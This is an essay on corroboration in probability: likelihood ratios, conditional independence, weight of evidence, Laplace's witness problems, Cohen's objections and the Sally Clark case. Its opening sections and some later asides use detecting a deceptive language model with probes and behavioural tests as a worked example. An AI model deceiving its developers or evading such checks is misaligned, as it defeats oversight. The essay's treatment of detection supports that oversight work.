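# When Agreement Between Two Methods Adds Confidence: A Probabilistic Analysis

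## How one piece of evidence adds to another

Corroboration is the support that a second piece of evidence gives to a hypothesis that earlier evidence already supports. A doctor who suspects a disease after one test orders a different kind of test, and a detective with one witness looks for another. Agreement usually makes the conclusion more probable than either result would alone. The increase depends on how often each method errs and whether the two tend to err together. Probability theory gives exact rules for calculating it, and philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have long argued over their use.

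The question also comes up for developers of large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, who want to know whether a model is inclined to deceive the people it works for. They can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to detect a property such as deception. They can also look at elicited behaviour, which is the model's conduct in tests designed to bring out a suspected tendency. If the probe suggests that the model is deceptive, the behavioural test may or may not agree, and someone has to decide how strongly to believe that it is. This decision can matter a great deal if the developer has promised to act, say by withdrawing the model, once certain evidence, called the trigger, turns up.

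### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 9/10 means odds of 9, and 1/2 means odds of 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability again, so odds of 7/5 mean a probability of 7/12.

Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis through its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a test that comes out either positive or negative, the ratio depends on two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and the false-positive rate is the probability of a positive result when it is false. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia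 of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003). Suppose a probe flags 80% of deceptive models and 8% of the others. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and a negative result has a ratio of 20% divided by 92%, or about 0.22.

Bayes' rule in odds form then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of H are its odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds after the evidence. The probability of H given evidence E is P(H and E) divided by P(E), and the probability of not-H given E is P(not-H and E) divided by P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and gives the posterior odds, which equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

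People can overestimate or underestimate how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) has a blood-matching example that shows both mistakes. An expert testifies that the defendant's blood matches blood at the crime scene, and that an unrelated person would match by chance 5% of the time. The 5% is the probability of a match if the defendant is *not* the source. Someone who mistakes it for the probability that he is not the source given a match will conclude that he is 95% likely to be the source. If the prior probability was 1%, and the true source would certainly match, the likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds rise from 1/99 to 20/99 and the probability rises to about 17%. In a town of 10,000 people, where about 500 would match, the same evidence raises the defendant's chance of being the source from 1 in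 10,000 to about 1 in 500. A defence lawyer who calls the match worthless because 1 in 500 is still small overlooks that increase. The match multiplies the odds by about 20, just as it did for the jury that started at 1%.

Both mistakes depend on an ambiguity in the word "confirm". In *Confirmation and Relevance*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon follows Rudolf Carnap in distinguishing an absolute sense, in which evidence confirms a hypothesis when it leaves the hypothesis highly probable, from a relevance sense, in which evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Evidence corroborates a hypothesis by raising its probability, but the hypothesis may still be improbable afterwards. Whether the resulting probability is high enough to act on is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the prior.

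### Two positive results

Suppose that 2% of models like the one under test are deceptive, and that the probe and the behavioural test each have the 80% and 8% figures above, so each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that their results are independent, in a sense made precise below. The prior odds of deception are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A positive probe result raises them to 10 to 49, a probability of 17%. A positive behavioural result as well raises them to 100 to 49, a probability of 67%.

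If the same calculation is applied to 10,000 models, 200 are deceptive and 9,800 are not. The probe flags 160 of the deceptive models and 784 of the others, so most of the flagged models are not deceptive. The behavioural test then flags 128 of the 160 deceptive models and about 63 of the 784 others. Of the roughly 191 models flagged by both methods, 128 are deceptive.

If the behavioural test is negative instead, it multiplies the odds after the probe by 0.22, and the probability falls from 17% to about 4%. That is still twice the initial 2%.

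These ratios don't depend on the prior, which is a large part of why they are useful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who disagree about whether a hypothesis is true can still agree on how strongly it predicts the data. Their disagreement is then visible in the prior, and it can be large. After the same two positive results, a prior of 0.1% rises to 9%, while a prior of 20% rises to 96%.

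### When multiplication is legitimate

Multiplying 10 by 10 was a shortcut. The general rule for two results A and B is:

P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not-H) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not-H)] × [P(B | A and H) / P(B | A and not-H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The joint likelihood ratio is the ratio of A times the ratio of B *given A*. This is the chain rule for joint evidence, and it holds however the results are related. The only difficult part is the last factor, which is how many times more often the behavioural test comes out positive for deceptive models than for innocent ones, among models that the probe has already flagged.

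At one extreme, B merely repeats A. If the behavioural result were a copy of the probe result, then given A it would be certain whether or not the model was deceptive, so its ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 17%. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, notes that a piece of evidence used twice adds nothing the second time, so long as each new item is weighed given everything already counted. Ordinary cases lie in between. Suppose the two methods share a source of error, so that the behavioural test still flags 80% of deceptive models but also flags 40% of the innocent models that the probe has wrongly flagged. Its ratio given the probe result is then 2, which makes the joint ratio 20 instead of 100 and the posterior probability 29% instead of 67%.

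Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Suppose two students answer a true-or-false question, neither knows the answer, and the hypothesis is that one copied from the other. Either student's answer of "true" is no evidence of copying on its own, because each student writes "true" with probability 1/2 whether or not there was copying. Each answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. But both students write "true" with probability 1/2 if there was copying and 1/4 if there was none, so the two answers together have a likelihood ratio of 2.

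Multiplying the two results' likelihood ratios is valid when the results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. This must hold both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Then P(B | A and H) equals P(B | H), P(B | A and not-H) equals P(B | not-H), and the last factor in the chain rule becomes B's own likelihood ratio.

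Conditional independence differs from unconditional independence, which means that learning A leaves the probability of B unchanged. Two informative tests that are conditionally independent will still agree more often than chance across all models, because both respond to whether a model is deceptive. In the example above, the behavioural test comes out positive for 9.4% of all models, but for 20% of those that the probe has flagged. A correlation between two methods across a mixed population is therefore not, by itself, a sign that they share errors. To find shared errors, one must look at the deceptive models and the innocent models separately.

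A robbery trial in Los Angeles shows what happens when nobody looks. The police had arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins because they fitted a description of the robbers, and the prosecutor put a college mathematician on the stand to assess it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the figures he was given to work with: 1 in 10 for a black man with a beard, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 3 for a white woman with blond hair, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car and 1 in 10 for a yellow convertible. Multiplied together they give 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, and in 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction. What the calculation needed was the probability that an innocent couple would show *all* the features, and beards and moustaches tend to go together. If every bearded man also had a moustache, those two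 features would have a joint probability of 1 in 10 and not 1 in 40, and the case against the couple would be four times weaker on that account alone. (Nor had anyone obtained the individual figures by a reliable method.)

The condition is often harder to meet when the hypothesis is false. "The model is deceptive" may describe a fairly definite state of affairs, but "the model is not deceptive" covers every other kind of model, and some of those may be odd in ways that set off alarms. A false alarm from the probe then makes it more likely that the model is one of the odd ones, which changes what to expect from the behavioural test. Good's survey *Weight of Evidence* says that conditional independence usually requires both the hypothesis and its negation to be simple statistical hypotheses, ones that assign definite probabilities to the possible results. In real questions about deception or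 guilt, the hypothesis and its negation seldom both do this.

### Weight of evidence

Good had learned to combine evidence during the Second World War, as a British codebreaker working with Alan Turing on the German naval Enigma cipher. Turing called the number by which evidence multiplies the odds the "factor". When Good remarked that this was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem, Turing said, "I suppose so." Statisticians now call this number the Bayes factor. For the simplest hypotheses it equals the likelihood ratio, which *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777.

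The codebreakers preferred adding to multiplying, so they worked with logarithms. Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor, which means that weights add when factors multiply. Turing's unit was the ban, a factor of ten. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, about the smallest weight that Good thought human judgement could detect. A factor of 2 is about 3 decibans, a factor of 10 is exactly 10, and a factor of 20 is about 13. On this scale the deceptive-model example starts at −17 decibans. The probe and the behavioural test add 10 each, which brings the total to +3, or odds of 2 to 1. Dependence between the two methods still matters, because the weight to add for the behavioural test is its weight given the probe result.

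Good's own example is a die that may be fair or may be loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by a factor of 2, and each other number multiplies them by 4/5, so a record of throws becomes a running total of +3 for a six and −1 for anything else. The throws are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the die is loaded, past throws don't help predict the next one. Until then, each six makes another six a little more likely.

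The die also illustrates a theorem of Turing's, that the average factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. If the die is fair, the factor in favour of loading is 2 one time in six and 4/5 the other five times, which averages to 1. In the probe example, the factor for an innocent model is 10 in 8% of cases and 0.22 in the rest, which also averages to 1. It follows that if a positive result on a test supports a hypothesis, a negative result must count against it, at least a little.

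Sound evidence can mislead even when it is added up correctly. If the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. Good called this result "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". It implies that an experiment that yields 16 decibans on average, a factor of 40, will yield less than 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5, about one time in six.

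Philosophers have proposed other measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and not all of them treat combined evidence the same way. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson took some requirements for independent evidence from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who wrote about weight of evidence in 1878. A large class of measures satisfies Peirce's requirements, but Fitelson argues that further natural constraints rule out all but a very small class.

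### When two supporting results refute

It would be natural to assume that two results which each support a hypothesis must at least support it together. They need not. Picture a building with two exits, each with an alarm, and let the hypothesis be that a lone intruder left through one of them during the night. An intruder sets off the alarm on the door he uses, and is equally likely to use either. On nights without an intruder, the wind sometimes rattles the doors. The probabilities (illustrative again) are these:

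| Alarms that sounded | If there was an intruder | If there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only the east door | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only the west door | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.6 |

A guard who hears that the east alarm sounded, and nothing about the west, has evidence with a ratio of 0.5 to 0.3, or 1.67, in favour of an intruder. The same holds for a guard who hears only that the west alarm sounded. Together, the two reports have a ratio of zero, because a lone intruder cannot leave by two doors. If one alarm sounded and the other is known to have been silent, the ratio is 5. A rule that called the police only when both alarms sounded would therefore call them only when there was no intruder.

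Carnap found a milder case, which Salmon retells. Ten players with equal chances enter a chess tournament. The local juniors are one man and two women, the local seniors two men, the out-of-town juniors two men, and the out-of-town seniors three women. Before any news, the probability that a man wins is 1/2. News that a local player won raises it to 3/5, since three of the five locals are men. News that a junior won also raises it to 3/5. But only one of the three local juniors is a man, so the two items together lower the probability to 1/3. Each item has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and multiplying the two would give 2.25. The true joint ratio is 1/2, because if the winner is local, being a junior is strong evidence that the winner is a woman. Salmon imagines two scientists who test the same hypothesis in separate laboratories and exchange positive findings. They cannot conclude from the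 two positive findings alone that the hypothesis has become more probable.

Conditional independence would rule out all such cases, because two ratios above 1 multiply to something above 1, but unconditional independence would not. Suppose the prior probability of an intruder is 33%. Then each alarm sounds on about 36.6% of nights, and both sound on about 13.4%, which is 36.6% of 36.6%. Anyone who checked the building's records would find practically no correlation between the two alarms. On a night when both sounded, they might then multiply 1.67 by 1.67 and report that the odds of an intruder had nearly tripled, although there was certainly no lone intruder that night.

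## Two independent witnesses name the same lottery ticket

Each alarm in the last example could only sound or stay silent, but witnesses often report something more specific, such as a name, a date or a number. Agreement on a specific answer can be much stronger evidence than a matching yes, because there are many ways to get such an answer wrong, and two people who make separate mistakes seldom make the same one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through a simple case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*.

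### From one witness to two

Someone draws one ticket from an urn of 1,000 numbered tickets. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says that ticket 79 was drawn. Laplace shows that the report is 90% likely to be true, even though the witness was far more likely to lie than ticket 79 was to be drawn.

If ticket 79 won, the witness names it with probability 9/10. If another ticket won, he names 79 only if he lies, which has probability 1/10, and picks 79 from the 999 losing tickets. Laplace assumes that he has no reason to prefer one losing ticket to another, so a lie names 79 with probability 1/999. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore 9/10 divided by 1/9,990, or 8,991. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 8,991 gives odds of exactly 9 to 1 that 79 won. The prior odds don't affect the result because the 1/999 chance that a lie names 79 cancels them.

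Now a second witness, equally truthful, also names 79. Suppose that their reports are independent once we know which ticket won. The second report has the same likelihood ratio as the first, and the odds rise to 9 × 8,991, or 80,919 to 1. For n tickets and two witnesses who are right with probabilities p and q, the odds are:

[p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)] × (n − 1)

Laplace derives an equivalent formula in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his larger treatise on probability. Each report contributes a factor of n − 1, because a wrong witness has n − 1 tickets to choose from. One of these factors cancels the ticket's low prior odds, and the remaining factor reflects how unlikely two wrong witnesses are to choose the same ticket. In Laplace's example, one witness is right nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. If they agree on one of 100 tickets, the odds are 2,079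 to 1 that they are right. With only two tickets, the odds are 21 to 1.

Laplace adds that the probability is much lower if the two liars could hear one another. Suppose that in the first example each witness still decides separately whether to lie, but when both lie, the second repeats the first's number. The factor of 999 then disappears, and the odds fall from 80,919 to 81.

### The yes-or-no formula

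An older formula also gives odds of 81 to 1 for these witnesses, and it does so however many tickets there are:

probability = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The history of this problem begins with a mistake, which Prevost and Lhuilier describe in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797). Jacob Bernoulli had proposed a rule for combining arguments, including some that prove a conclusion in certain cases and prove nothing in the rest. Later writers applied it to witnesses, multiplying the probabilities that each was lying and subtracting the product from 1. By this method, two witnesses who are each right nine times in ten would make a fact 99% probable. Two who are each right half the time would make it 75% probable, although each is no more reliable than a coin toss.

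Johann Lambert found that the rule wrongly includes cases where one witness is right and the other is wrong. Two witnesses who agree about a simple fact must both be right or both be wrong, so removing those cases leaves pq for truth and (1 − p)(1 − q) for falsehood, which gives the formula above. Lambert's full version also allowed for careless witnesses, whose testimony is no evidence either way, but Prevost and Lhuilier left them out to get the simpler form. Archbishop Richard Whately still taught the older rule in his nineteenth-century logic textbook. George Boole, the English logician, explained that Whately had confused the probability that the evidence proves a conclusion with the probability that the conclusion is true given evidence that falls short of proof.

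Lambert's correction is right when a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. The first hidden assumption is the even prior odds, which Laplace states outright. In modern work on majority voting, *13 theorems in search of truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, lists even prior odds and exactly two alternatives among its assumptions. The limit to two alternatives matters just as much, because two wrong witnesses must agree when there is only one wrong answer.

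With 1,000 tickets, the formula uses prior odds of 1 instead of 1/999 and a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 8,991 for each report. With one witness, these errors cancel and the formula gives the correct odds of 9 to 1, which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. With two witnesses, they don't cancel, and the formula understates the odds by a factor of 999.

The yes-or-no formula can also overstate the odds. Laplace imagines an urn with 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness, again truthful nine times in ten, who says that the white ball was drawn. The prior is 1 in 1,000, as it was for ticket 79. But a witness who sees a black ball and lies can only say it was white, so the likelihood ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 9/1,008, a little under 1%. If a second such witness agrees, the odds are still about 12 to 1 against the white ball, whereas the yes-or-no formula would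 give 81 to 1 in favour.

Boole used the formula himself before he examined the general problem in an 1857 memoir, which appears in his *Studies in Logic and Probability*. He assumed that the probability of a fact given each testimony alone was known, and asked for its probability given both together. Kelland remarked in *Professor Kelland's Address on delivering the Keith Medal to Professor Boole* (1858) that writers on the subject tended to adopt "one general standard of reference" although the problem involved many different conditions. He thought Boole's memoir would be valuable as criticism of their work even if its own foundations failed.

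Let o be the prior odds, a the odds after the first testimony alone, and b the odds after the second alone. If the testimonies are conditionally independent, the odds after both are a × b / o. We divide by o because a and b each include the prior, which should count only once. The yes-or-no formula omits this division. For the lottery witnesses, the odds are 9 × 9 / (1/999) = 80,919, as before.

Boole's claim that two testimonies which each leave the mind evenly balanced will also do so when combined is true only if the prior odds were even. If the prior probability was 1 in 1,000 and each testimony alone would raise it to 1/2, the two together raise the odds to 999 to 1 in favor.

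The formula also implies that opposed witnesses cancel in pairs. Prevost and Lhuilier showed that when equally reliable witnesses disagree about a fact, the result depends only on the difference between the number who affirm it and the number who deny it. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, traces the same result for juries to a formula of Condorcet's. Laplace thought it absurd to treat a court that divides 112 to 100 like a unanimous court of twelve. He was right about real courts, because the cancellation holds only if we know beforehand how reliable the judges are. When we don't, a vote of 112 to 100 is evidence that each judge does little better than chance.

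### Poor witnesses and popular mistakes

If each witness in the 1,000-ticket example is right only one time in ten, the yes-or-no formula gives odds of 81 to 1 against any ticket they both name. The correct calculation gives 1/9 × 1/9 × 999, or about 12 to 1 in favour.

In a million draws, both witnesses are right about 10,000 times. Both are wrong about 810,000 times, but they name the same losing ticket in only one of every 999 of those cases, or about 811 times. So they agree about 10,811 times and are right in about 10,000 of these. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis later relied on the same effect when he argued that agreement among unreliable witnesses can establish what they say.

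The second report also makes the first more credible. If only one witness names ticket 79, he has a 10% chance of being right. Once the other names it too, that chance is over 92%. *Corroborative Evidence* uses "corroboration" only for this effect, where one piece of evidence makes another more credible, and distinguishes it from separate reasons converging on a conclusion.

All of this assumes that errors fall evenly on the losing tickets. They may not, because, as Laplace mentions, a witness may have a motive for naming a certain ticket, perhaps because he has a stake in it, and an honest witness may mistake the winning ticket for one that resembles it. In the table below, both witnesses are right nine times in ten and their reports are independent given the winning ticket. Only the pattern of their errors changes from row to row. The figures for the first witness in the top and third rows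 follow from Laplace's calculations, and the rest are illustrative.

| What a mistaken witness does | Odds for 79 after one report | Odds for 79 after two |
|---|---|---|
| Picks evenly among the losing tickets | 9 | 80,919 |
| Half the time names the winner's one look-alike, otherwise picks evenly among the rest | 9 | 324 |
| Names 79 one time in nine | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| Names 79 half the time | 0.02 | 0.32 |

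In the last row, two witnesses who are each right nine times in ten agree on ticket 79, and they are probably wrong. Ticket 79 rarely wins, but half of the witnesses' errors name it, so most reports of it are mistaken. Their agreement would be far more convincing on a ticket that mistaken witnesses don't favour. If both named ticket 500, and mistaken witnesses who don't say 79 spread their answers evenly, the odds that they were right would be about 322,000 to 1. This is stronger evidence than the same agreement when all errors were spread evenly, because fewer errors now land on 500.

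The look-alike case is easier to overlook because testing either witness alone would not reveal the problem. Each ticket is equally likely to be named by mistake, so a single report is as strong evidence as before. But if 79 did not win, the first report makes it more likely that the winner was the ticket that looks like 79, which the second witness may well misread too. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by about 36 instead of 8,991. The witnesses are not independent given only that 79 lost. Like "the model is not deceptive", "79 lost" covers many different cases, and in one of them both witnesses can easily make the same mistake.

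If witnesses are poor, a popular answer can remove the benefit of agreement. Suppose they are right one time in ten and one in nine of their errors is "79". They then say "79" with probability 1/10 whether or not it won. The likelihood ratio is 1, so any number of such witnesses could name ticket 79 without raising its probability above 1 in 1,000.

### Cohen's challenge

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought the problem went beyond the choice of formula. He discussed it in *How Can One Testimony Corroborate Another?* (1976) and again in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), where he argued that mathematical probability is a poor model of sound reasoning in law and elsewhere. *Cohen on Inductive Probability and the Law of Evidence* counts six paradoxes that he raised about using mathematical probability in court. His difficulties included corroboration and the combination of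 separate elements in a civil claim.

The yes-or-no formula was easy to criticize. If each of two witnesses is right four times in ten, the formula gives a 31% chance that they are right when they agree, so agreement makes them less credible than either was alone. A judge would normally expect the reverse, above all if the witnesses had no contact and told the same unlikely story. Cohen proposed grading conclusions on a different scale, which he called inductive or Baconian, after Francis Bacon. The grade depends on how many relevant ways of being wrong the evidence has ruled out, and grades don't multiply as probabilities do.

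The lottery calculation already answers part of this charge. With 1,000 tickets and evenly spread errors, if two witnesses are each right four times in ten and name the same ticket, that ticket is 444 times as likely to have won as not. Agreement rules out many ways of being wrong, as Cohen wanted, and ordinary probability theory accounts for this. His objection is strong against using the yes-or-no formula wherever two witnesses agree, but much weaker against the theory behind it.

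A longer dispute concerned the prior. Critics understood Cohen to hold that the less probable a story was beforehand, the more probable it becomes when witnesses agree on it. The philosopher Erik Olsson argued against this in 2002. Bovens, Fitelson, Hartmann and Snyder replied with a defence of Cohen and improvements to Olsson's probabilistic model. Olsson accepted several of the improvements but not the defence.

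By Bayes' rule, a lower prior always means a lower posterior if the likelihood ratios stay the same. This is why adding black balls in the white ball example makes the witnesses less credible. Adding tickets to a lottery also lowers the prior of each ticket, but it makes each ticket a less likely mistake too. With two witnesses, the second effect is larger. When Laplace went from two tickets to 100, the prior fell from 1/2 to 1/100, but the odds after both reports rose from 21:1 to 2,079:1.

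Bovens and Hartmann, in *Testimony* (2003), discuss this phenomenon as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a less plausible report from several independent witnesses warrants more confidence than a more plausible one would. Suppose one story has prior odds 100 times lower than another, and witnesses are equally likely to tell either story if it is true. Two reports square the effect of the error rate, so the odder story ends up more credible if a mistaken witness is more than 10 times less likely to tell it than the ordinary one. If mistaken witnesses are only 5 times less likely to tell it, the ordinary story remains more credible. Oddness helps only because it makes a shared mistake less likely, and mistaken witnesses are likely to tell some odd stories, such as one about a well-known local ghost.

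### When a second witness must help

By the chain rule, a second report raises the probability of a hypothesis whenever its likelihood ratio given the first report is above 1, provided the first report left the hypothesis uncertain. If the witnesses are independent and their errors are evenly spread, the second report meets this condition when the second witness does better than a random guess, which with n tickets means being right more than one time in n. A witness who is right one time in ten raises the probability if there are 1,000 tickets, leaves it unchanged if there are ten, and lowers it if there are two. Laplace makes the same point with a witness who is right four times in ten. His report lowers the probability of one of two equally likely numbers from 50% to 40%, but it would raise the probability of one of three.

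Cohen sought a general guarantee that a second testimony adds confidence, without requiring full conditional independence. He assumed that each testimony raises the probability of a fact on its own. He also required that the first testimony not make the second less likely if the fact is true, or more likely if it is false. Under these conditions, the likelihood ratio of the second testimony given the first is at least as large as it was alone. It therefore stays above 1, so the second testimony raises the probability of the fact further.

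The two exit alarms in the previous section break the condition for a true hypothesis, because a lone intruder who sets off one alarm cannot set off the other. The look-alike tickets break the condition for a false hypothesis, but the second witness still multiplies the odds by 36. The conditions are therefore sufficient for corroboration but not necessary.

*The corroboration paradox* (Wagner, 2013) discusses Cohen's search for such conditions alongside an argument by the philosopher John Pollock. Pollock held that two pieces of supporting evidence have a negligible probability of failing to corroborate each other, so we may assume corroboration until we have reason to doubt it. That assumption may be an adequate starting point when we know nothing about how the evidence arose, but it doesn't help when we know, for example, that both witnesses read the same newspaper. Investigators should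 usually look for such facts.

We should also check that the witnesses are talking about the same thing. In another of Laplace's examples, one urn contains a million white balls and another a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one urn, drops it into the other, and then draws a ball from that other urn. One witness saw the first draw, another saw the second, and both report a white ball. Each is truthful nine times in ten, so either report would be believable alone. But if the first ball was white, the second came from an urn with one white ball among a million black ones. The second report therefore lowers the probability that the first ball was white from 90% to about 50%.

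People don't always take these differences into account. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* describes experiments in which participants who had to combine a lot of evidence in their heads sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroborative and overvalued testimony that only repeated evidence they already had.

A matching detail is stronger evidence than a matching yes to the extent that mistaken witnesses are less likely to agree on it. On a yes-or-no question, two mistaken witnesses always give the same answer. With 1,000 tickets and evenly spread errors, they name the same wrong ticket one time in 999. If half of all errors go to one popular ticket, they match about one time in four, which removes most of the advantage of having 1,000 possible answers. The wrong answers people actually give are therefore a better guide to the value of a match than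 the number of possible answers. If two witnesses independently recall the same three digits from a getaway car's number plate, their agreement is strong evidence when mistaken witnesses would scatter over hundreds of combinations. It is weaker if the local news had already broadcast those digits, because a witness who never saw the plate could easily have supplied them.

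## Reports that share a source of error: the Sally Clark trial and the unanimous identity parade

A shared cause of error is harder to deal with when nobody has identified it. An investigator who suspects that two witnesses read the same newspaper can ask them, but people often treat two reports as independent because they know of no connection between them. An expert witness did this at Sally Clark's murder trial in England in 1999, where the two "reports" were the deaths of two babies.

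According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), the judgment that eventually freed her, Sally Clark was a solicitor from Cheshire whose son Christopher died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks. Her second son, Harry, died in January 1998, aged 8 weeks. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both, by ten votes to two. Most of the trial concerned medical evidence, but the paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow also told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. He compared it to backing long-odds winners of the Grand National, a horse race, year after year. (A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome, is the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation.)

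### Squaring 1 in 8,543

*Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which the statistician Philip Dawid wrote for Clark's appeal, traces the figure to a study of infant deaths in five regions between 1993 and 1996. The study found 363 cot deaths among about 470,000 births, or roughly 1 in 1,300. It also gave a rate of 1 in 8,543 for households with no smokers, at least one wage, and a mother who was either over 26 or having her first child. Multiplying 8,543 by itself gives about 73 million.

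The multiplication is correct only if a first cot death in such a family leaves the chance of a second at 1 in 8,543. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that the court had heard no evidence for this. It argued that unknown genetic or environmental factors might well predispose some families to cot death, which would make a second death much more likely after a first.

Suppose, for illustration, that one family in 100 has a hidden trait that makes cot death 30 times as likely as in the other 99, and that the average risk is still 1 in 8,543. The risk is then about 1 in 370 with the trait and 1 in 11,000 without it. Within any one family, the two deaths are independent. But once a family has had one cot death, the chance that it has the trait rises from 1% to 23%, and the risk to the next baby rises to about 1 in 1,400, six times the average. The chance of two cot deaths is then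 1 in 12 million.

Ray Hill, a mathematician at the University of Salford, tried to estimate how much one cot death in a family raises the chance of another. *Beyond reasonable doubt* (Joyce, 2002) reports his early result that siblings of babies who die of cot death are 10 to 22 times as likely as the average baby to die the same way. His 2004 estimate was lower, between 5 and 10 times, according to the Folbigg Inquiry's *Recurrence* (2019), a review by the lawyers assisting an Australian inquiry into another mother's convictions. Applying the later estimate to Meadow's figure of 1 in 8,543 would put the chance of two cot deaths between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 7 million. That probably overcorrects, because Hill compared siblings with the average baby, and some of the difference comes from smoking and poverty, which Meadow's figure had already excluded.

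Other estimates vary too. The Folbigg review cites several studies that found a five- or sixfold increase, but also the paediatrician Christopher Bacon's conclusion that most such figures were too high. *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy* (Garstang, Campbell, Cohen et al., 2020) examined babies born into British families after an earlier sudden unexpected death. It found 3.93 such deaths per 1,000 births, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Examining recurrent SUDI in families*. The study that Meadow used had found about 1 per 1,000 in the general population. The comparison is only rough, because the two studies cover different periods and the 2020 study uses a wider category than cot death.

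The philosopher Neven Sesardic defended Meadow in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007). He pointed out that whether cot deaths in a family are independent is a question for paediatricians, and quoted several cot death researchers who believed they were. Parents who have lost one baby may also watch the next more carefully, which would lower the risk. Sesardic thought that a first cot death raised the risk of a second at most fourfold, making the chance of two in a family like Clark's at most 1 in 18 million. He was right that general reasoning about genes and households can't settle the size of the effect, or even its direction. But Meadow needed a positive reason to believe in independence before multiplying, and he gave the jury none. The Court of Appeal added that if the 1 in 73 million figure were right, the national scheme for supporting parents after a cot death would be guarding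 against a risk too small to matter.

### Two murders are rare as well

A better estimate of the chance of two cot deaths would not have made Meadow's figure a sound guide to guilt. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* repeats the calculation with a 4.3-fold increase in risk after the first death and gets about 1 in 17 million. That is still tiny, so assuming independence cannot have been the only mistake.

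Dawid considered the other mistake far more important. The jury heard how rarely two babies in one family die of cot death, but not how rarely a parent murders two babies. The question was which of these two extremely rare events was more likely to have caused the deaths. Dawid gave an artificial example in which two cot deaths occur in 1 family in 5 million and two murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families, 30 would lose two babies to cot death and 10 to murder. If those were the only explanations, a parent whose two babies had died would have a three-in-four chance of being innocent, before anyone looked at the medical evidence.

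Making the comparison with real data requires knowing how often parents kill babies and how often a parent who has killed one baby kills the next. Hill started from about 30 infant homicides a year among 650,000 births in England and Wales, or 1 in 21,700. He put the probability of a second killing after a first at 0.0078. Sesardic thought both figures were too low. Because a cot death is by definition unexplained, some recorded cot deaths are probably concealed homicides. If 10% of them are, the true homicide rate is about 1 in 8,000. He used 0.1 for the chance of a second killing, which he took from Joyce.

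The table combines these figures. It uses rates for the whole population, because Sesardic could find no reliable homicide rate for families like Clark's.

| Assumptions | Two cot deaths | Two murders | Odds of cot deaths to murders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill's figures, but with independent cot deaths | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 2.8 million | 1.6 |
| Hill's figures, with a second cot death 5 to 10 times as likely | 1 in 340,000 to 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | 8 to 16 |
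| Sesardic's figures, with independent cot deaths | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 81,000 | 0.04 |
| Sesardic's figures, with a second cot death 4 times as likely | 1 in 520,000 | 1 in 81,000 | 0.15 |

Two cot deaths are more likely than two murders under Hill's figures, even if we keep Meadow's assumption of independence, but two murders are more likely under Sesardic's, even if we drop it. The two men disagree mostly about concealed homicides and repeat killings, and neither had much data on those. Sesardic admitted that nobody can observe how often parents kill again after an undetected murder.

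The table also leaves out other possibilities. Joyce points out that Christopher's original autopsy had found a respiratory infection, and that far more babies die of natural causes overall than of cot death. One baby might have died naturally and the other not. Whatever odds resulted would still have to be multiplied by a factor for the medical evidence. In Dawid's example, medical signs that are five times as likely after murder turn odds of 3 to 1 for cot death into 5 to 3 for murder.

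The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions mainly because Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined both babies, had not disclosed laboratory results suggesting that Harry might have died of an infection. The judges added that the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal if the court had heard full argument on them.

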